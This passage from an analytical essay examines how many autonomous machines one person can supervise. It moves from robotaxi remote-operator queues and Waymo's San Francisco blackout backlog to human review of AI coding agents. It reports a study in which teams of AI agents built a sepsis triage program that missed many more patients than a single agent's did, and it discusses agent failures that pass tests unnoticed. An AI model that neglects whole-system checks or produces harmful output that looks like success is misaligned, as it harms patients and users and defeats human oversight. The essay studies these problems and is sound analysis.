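| 13 | 64% | 1 second | 95% |

A company that wants to answer 95% of requests within ten seconds therefore needs 13 people on duty, or one for every 77 cars. They would be idle more than a third of the time, but cutting the team to nine would leave the average car waiting more than a minute.

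Keeping 13 people on duty also takes far more than 13 employees. May Mobility, which runs small driverless shuttle fleets, told the senator that its remote staff take 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of eight and a quarter hours. If each person worked those hours five days a week, a company would need about 63 people to keep 13 at their desks day and night, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

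Small fleets need more people per car. By the same formula, 100 of these cars need three people on duty, while a fleet of ten equally autonomous cars needs two, or one for every five cars. Comparing companies' autonomy by their ratios is therefore unreliable unless their fleets are about the same size. Fleet size may partly explain WeRide's ratio in Saudi Arabia.

### When the requests come together

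If each car needs help five times as often, the fleet sends 2,500 requests an hour. Thirteen agents can answer 780 an hour, so the queue grows by 1,720 an hour, or about 29 a minute. After ten minutes, 287 cars are waiting, and a new request will take about 22 minutes to reach an agent. Erlang C gives no average wait here because the queue in the model never stops growing.

A real queue can't grow larger than the fleet, and a car that stops to wait sends no further requests. If every request stopped the car until an agent answered, the queue would level off with roughly 690 of the 1,000 cars stuck, each for nearly an hour. To restore the original standard of service, the company would need 50 people on duty. That is less than five times the original 13, because larger teams cope better with random arrivals, but few companies would pay the extra 37 people to wait for a rare emergency.

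The queue can also become long without any lasting rise in requests. Suppose 50 of the cars reach a problem at the same moment and each needs exactly one minute of help. Thirteen agents need four rounds to help them all, so the last cars wait three minutes, although the hour's total has risen by only a tenth. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) develops a staffing method, based on the probability that demand exceeds the number of agents, for remote support centres whose requests arrive in large batches like this.

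*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that if all American vehicles drove themselves, 19,072 remote operators would be enough for the country's normal driving. But if the authorities closed a large area to traffic in a national emergency, those operators could face 147,000 requests at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

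Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at junctions with dark signals, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

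Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted each stop as a separate car.

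Even a small share of stops can do a lot of harm. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the electrical substation fire that had caused the power cut. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

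Attention demand would include the cars' requests but not the calls from firefighters, who needed somebody to move a car and did not want to supervise one. The company was least able to answer those calls when its cars were causing the most trouble. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports many other incidents in which first responders had to contact remote staff or disable the automated driving themselves.

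Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who had measured waiting times with Mitchell in the unmanned aircraft experiment, saw it as a reason to regulate how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman is right that the company could have withdrawn its cars sooner, but the software also contributed by sending many separate requests about a single power cut.

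Waymo's main changes deal with that duplication. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more information and reduces the number of requests. One human decision can thus apply to many machines, like a swarm commander's group order. An alert also warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At the hearing, Waymo said it had given hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond, or give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

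These measures should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood might produce different questions. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) also points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Agents who take the next request from a pool have no obvious way to do this. Fan-out assumes that robots are independent, but the cars no longer were once they filled the same junction.

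### What the rules assume about supervision

As of 2024, no jurisdiction required one remote operator for every automated vehicle, according to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. Jurisdictions regulate different things instead. American drone law, by contrast, still requires one pilot per aircraft by default.

| Rules | Who supervises | Vehicles per person | Speed of response |
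|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 law on autonomous driving | A "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the driving system | No fixed limit | Without undue delay, but no set number of seconds |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed operator, if nobody in the vehicle is in charge | No limit in the Act | Left to regulations |
| California | The company's trained remote staff | No fixed ratio | Two minutes to direct cars away from an emergency area after an official message |
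| US small drones, Part 107 | A certified remote pilot | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver | The pilot must be able to direct the drone throughout the flight |

The drone rule treats every aircraft like a robot steered by joystick, with a fan-out of one, however well it flies itself. A company can benefit from a longer neglect time only with a waiver. The German law is closer to the neglect school, since it lets one supervisor look after several vehicles on the assumption that each can keep itself safe until the supervisor responds. It also involves a person in the decision when the vehicle proposes an unusual manoeuvre, much like level 5 on the ten-level scale. The British Act is neutral between the two accounts, because it makes a company responsible without specifying how its staff should divide the work.

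California comes closest to the collaboration school, because its rules cover the help emergency crews need from a fleet as well as the help the cars need from their operators. The state also makes companies report stops of two minutes or more, which would reveal a shortage of staff whatever the official ratio. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the national road-safety regulator to investigate.

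A fixed ratio would be a poor remedy for what happened in San Francisco. In the example with 1,000 cars, a limit of 40 cars per person would put 25 people on duty, nearly twice as many as an ordinary day requires, and they would still fall behind if requests rose fivefold. A limit on waiting time would work better if companies had to take cars off the road when they could not meet it. Zoox told the senator that it already monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

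## People who direct software agents (2024 to 2026)

Some office workers now also supervise software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with limited human input. A programmer might ask one to fix a fault in a payroll program, leave it to change the code and run the tests, and come back to check the result. The robot researchers' terms fit this arrangement fairly well. Neglect time is the length of an unattended run, and interaction time is the time the programmer spends writing the request, answering questions and reviewing the work.

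Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes, and the programmer spends 5 minutes writing the request and 10 reviewing the result. The fan-out is (45 + 15) / 15 = 4. If a bigger job takes the agent 90 minutes but needs 10 minutes of instructions and 40 of review, the fan-out falls to (90 + 50) / 50 = 2.8. These figures are invented, but long reviews are plausible because the programmer has to understand how all the changes fit together.

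Faster agents look worse by this formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode that lets one Claude model produce output 2.5 times as quickly. At that speed the 45-minute job takes 18 minutes and the fan-out falls from 4 to 2.2, although the programmer still spends 15 minutes on the job and gets the result sooner. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same flaw with slow robots.

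### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what software agents can do is the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need for them. It is also given in hours and is easy to mistake for a neglect time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

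Those five hours are how long the task would take a person. The model might finish in 30 minutes, so a user who planned to come back after five hours would leave it idle for most of that time. Half the time, the user would also find that the model had failed, and few employers would accept that failure rate. METR's tests also exclude human help, whereas neglect time describes a machine whose operator will return.

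A neglect time can also be much longer than a time horizon. Some of Anthropic's customers use agents to watch a mailbox and alert staff to urgent messages. Such an agent could run for days, even though a person could deal with each message in a minute.

A higher success rate can save human time even if runs stay the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. If each attempt takes 30 minutes of instructions and review, and the researcher repeats failed attempts, a success takes an average of 130 minutes of human time at the March rate and 65 at the October rate. At the March rate, a researcher with a two-hour task would have spent less time doing it alone. Success also varied with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that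 involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

### A scale based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It names each level of its scale after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
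|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and supplies things like missing passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs, and can only shut the agent down |

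A developer can put the same agent at any of these levels. In Feng and colleagues' example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user reads. At level 3 it does the research and asks which topics to explore further, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. Capability is therefore a poor guide to autonomy, since a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step.

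Feng and colleagues expect communication to be most frequent and richest at level 2, where the user and the agent work on the same job. Moving from level 1 to level 2 would increase interaction, as the collaboration school predicts, and moving from level 2 to level 5 would reduce it, as the neglect school predicts. But Feng and colleagues describe how developers might build agents and did not measure any, so the scale can't show how much time users spend interacting with agents.

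The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review, includes an older scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while on Feng's scale the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels, so a company using the framework needs to know which scale its supplier is using.

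Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The evaluator first runs the agent alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, the evaluator runs it again with approvals, then with advice, and continues to add help until it passes. The result is the least involvement the agent needs for acceptable work, which resembles neglect time. But it identifies only the kind of involvement, so an employer would have to measure the time separately. An agent that needs forty approvals of two seconds each would be at level 4, as would one that needs a single approval after an hour's reading.

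### How people use a coding agent

Anthropic's study has the best data on what users do. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, its coding agent, and some from other companies' software that uses Claude. In Claude Code, the company timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

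The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users' trust and ambition, and the product itself, also contributed.

The length of a turn only approximates neglect time. Many turns end because the job was small, and the agent might have been able to work alone for longer. A user may also watch the screen for all 45 minutes of a long turn, so the agent is working unaided but is not being neglected.

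By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

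Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, autonomy removes many short exchanges and adds a few less predictable ones. A cautious user has to approve all 20 actions in a 20-action turn, while an experienced user interrupts about 9 turns in 100. The neglect school would expect this steep drop in frequency. But a user can't interrupt at the right moment without knowing what the agent is doing, and neither figure includes the time users spend finding out.

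Experienced users interrupt more often per turn, but they may not interrupt more often per hour. Anthropic did not publish turn lengths by experience, but if new users' turns lasted one minute and experienced users' turns lasted two, a new user would interrupt after every 20 minutes of the agent's work on average and an experienced user after every 22. Not all of the interruptions were corrections. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

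Experience may not have caused either increase. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step.

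Harder tasks seem to produce more conversation between people and a capable agent, which favours the collaboration school. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of all its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. In other companies' software, however, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

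Inside Anthropic, the number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions fits the neglect school's prediction, though Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well.

### Approvals that nobody thinks about

Approving every action takes time and may achieve little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If each prompt takes five seconds, a user would spend over eight minutes answering 100 prompts and reject three. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a person who nearly always says yes may stop reading the prompts, a problem that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. They add that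 an agent that needs only one simple approval to finish a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscription plans. This mode lets the agent go ahead without these constant requests. The company says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The announcement promotes a product, and the customers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. The new default will also make future usage figures harder to interpret, because a beginner who leaves the setting alone will look as trusting as an expert who turned auto mode on before it was the default.

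### Two companies describe their own work

Two disclosures from October 2026 seem to disagree about how much people still contribute to code. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its engineers increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing code line by line (Infobae, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

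Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counted whether a person took part. Both figures could be true of one company, because a person can steer a change that AI writes. In Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Sundar Pichai describes Google's engineers as supervising teams of agents. If his 75% and Google DeepMind's 88% covered the same changes, then in at least 63% of them AI would have written the code and a person would have been involved. The sets of changes differ somewhat, because Pichai was speaking about the whole company six months earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

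Neither company's percentage measures how much time people spend steering changes. A person can steer a change with one sentence or a day of discussion. Infobae notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't define "contribution" or disclose how much code goes into use without human edits.

The filing gives a reason to doubt that people read all the code. Engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and can read 400 lines an hour, reading the 4,500 lines they would now be responsible for each day would take more than 11 hours. At any plausible reading speed, engineers must be skimming, checking samples or leaving much of the review to software. Claude already does some of the reviewing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

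### Waiting for a reviewer

Other companies have a measurable delay at this stage. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before merging it into the main program. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but there was no significant change in how quickly the companies finished tracked tasks and features, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

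TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. This elapsed time includes nights, weekends and waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers spent 49% longer reading.

The study's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much their work grew. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, and there were more pull requests, so the total number of comments rose by about 66%. By March 2026, AI agents wrote 23.3% of comments. If agents had written none before, people were writing about 27% more comments than they used to. The share of employees who did reviews also rose by 14%, so each reviewer was writing about 12% more comments.

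Comments are a crude measure of effort, but this suggests that a modest increase in work came with a large increase in delay. This happens in queues when people are already busy. In the earlier example, giving an operator a fifth A robot raised the average wait by half. Corrections may also explain part of the delay, since reviewers asked for changes in nearly twice the share of requests, and every correction sends the work back for another round.

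Some of the waiting may be more like the lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell measured than like a queue. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, examined 2.7 million pull requests and found that those made by agents waited more than five times as long for review as others. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* describes a lack of ownership as one of the main problems, because nobody may be responsible for getting an agent's independent change checked. Adding reviewers would not help much if each one assumed that somebody else was responsible for the change.

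Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou studied 25,264 agent-made pull requests from mid-2025 and found that a single developer did all the reviewing and fixing for 78.9% of them (Help Net Security, *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026). The pattern held even in small projects with more than 30 such requests in three months. But the median project had only one or two, so few of these reviewers can have been overloaded by agents at the time.

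The productivity gain from agents also shrinks between writing code and releasing software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that worked alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the difference to human bottlenecks. An employer who based staffing on the amount of code written would greatly overestimate how much finished software the agents deliver.

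Much less is known about how many agents one person can direct at once. Business Standard reports that Anthropic told investors its staff can use several agents for work that would traditionally need a larger team, but it gives no number per person. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The heaviest users may be running many agents in parallel, or a few very expensive ones. In NYU Tandon's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, says that managing several agents can leave developers with less control over their own time. A test of this would have to measure how long each agent waits and how long its user takes to remember what the agent was doing.

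### Teams of agents that check less

A company could try to reduce its reviewers' workload by having agents check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents are as careful as a single agent. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

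The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Any program that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half the sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. But better models do not always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that balanced limiting misinformation against getting page views.

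Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others are present. Each coder had one module to write. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did discover it.

Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence for their explanation, but something else could have made the single agents both more thorough and more cautious. Another weakness is that the AI model used to judge the behaviour from transcripts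 had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The best results came when the manager both wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead mainly restored the testing and fixing. The specification had almost no effect on those, but seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Group chats sometimes helped, but having agents review each other's work was unreliable, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

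All the agents were Claude models and none of the reviewers were people. Still, a human supervisor who checks eight interdependent modules one at a time could easily make the same mistake, because a fault in how the modules work together may not be visible in any one of them.

### Failures that look like success

Measuring neglect time requires being able to see performance fall. This was easy in the mazes, where a stuck robot stopped making progress. The sepsis program could run without errors, stay within its budget and still miss half the patients who needed treatment. A supervisor who tracked only errors and costs would see no decline and could conclude that the agents needed no attention.

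Hidden faults can also accumulate during a long run. If an agent has a 2% chance in each hour of introducing a fault that its tests don't detect, the chance of at least one is 15% after 8 hours and 55% after 40. Its test results would still look perfect, so a neglect time calculated from them would be unlimited.

A reviewer's acceptance doesn't prove quality either. Raida told Help Net Security that single reviewers merged 81.2% of the agents' pull requests and groups merged 80.3%. The study didn't follow the code after it was merged, so it can't show whether single reviewers or groups let more faults through. Return on human effort would have the same weakness if it counted every merged change as a completed task.

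How long an agent can safely run therefore depends on how soon an independent check would catch a fault and how much harm the fault could do before then. An agent that edits a copy of a program can work all night if somebody tests the result before anyone uses it, but an agent that writes to customers may need a check before it sends its first message.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If these were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so a company could require approval for irreversible actions alone. Its staff would then see far fewer requests, and might read them more carefully than people who approve 97 out of 100.
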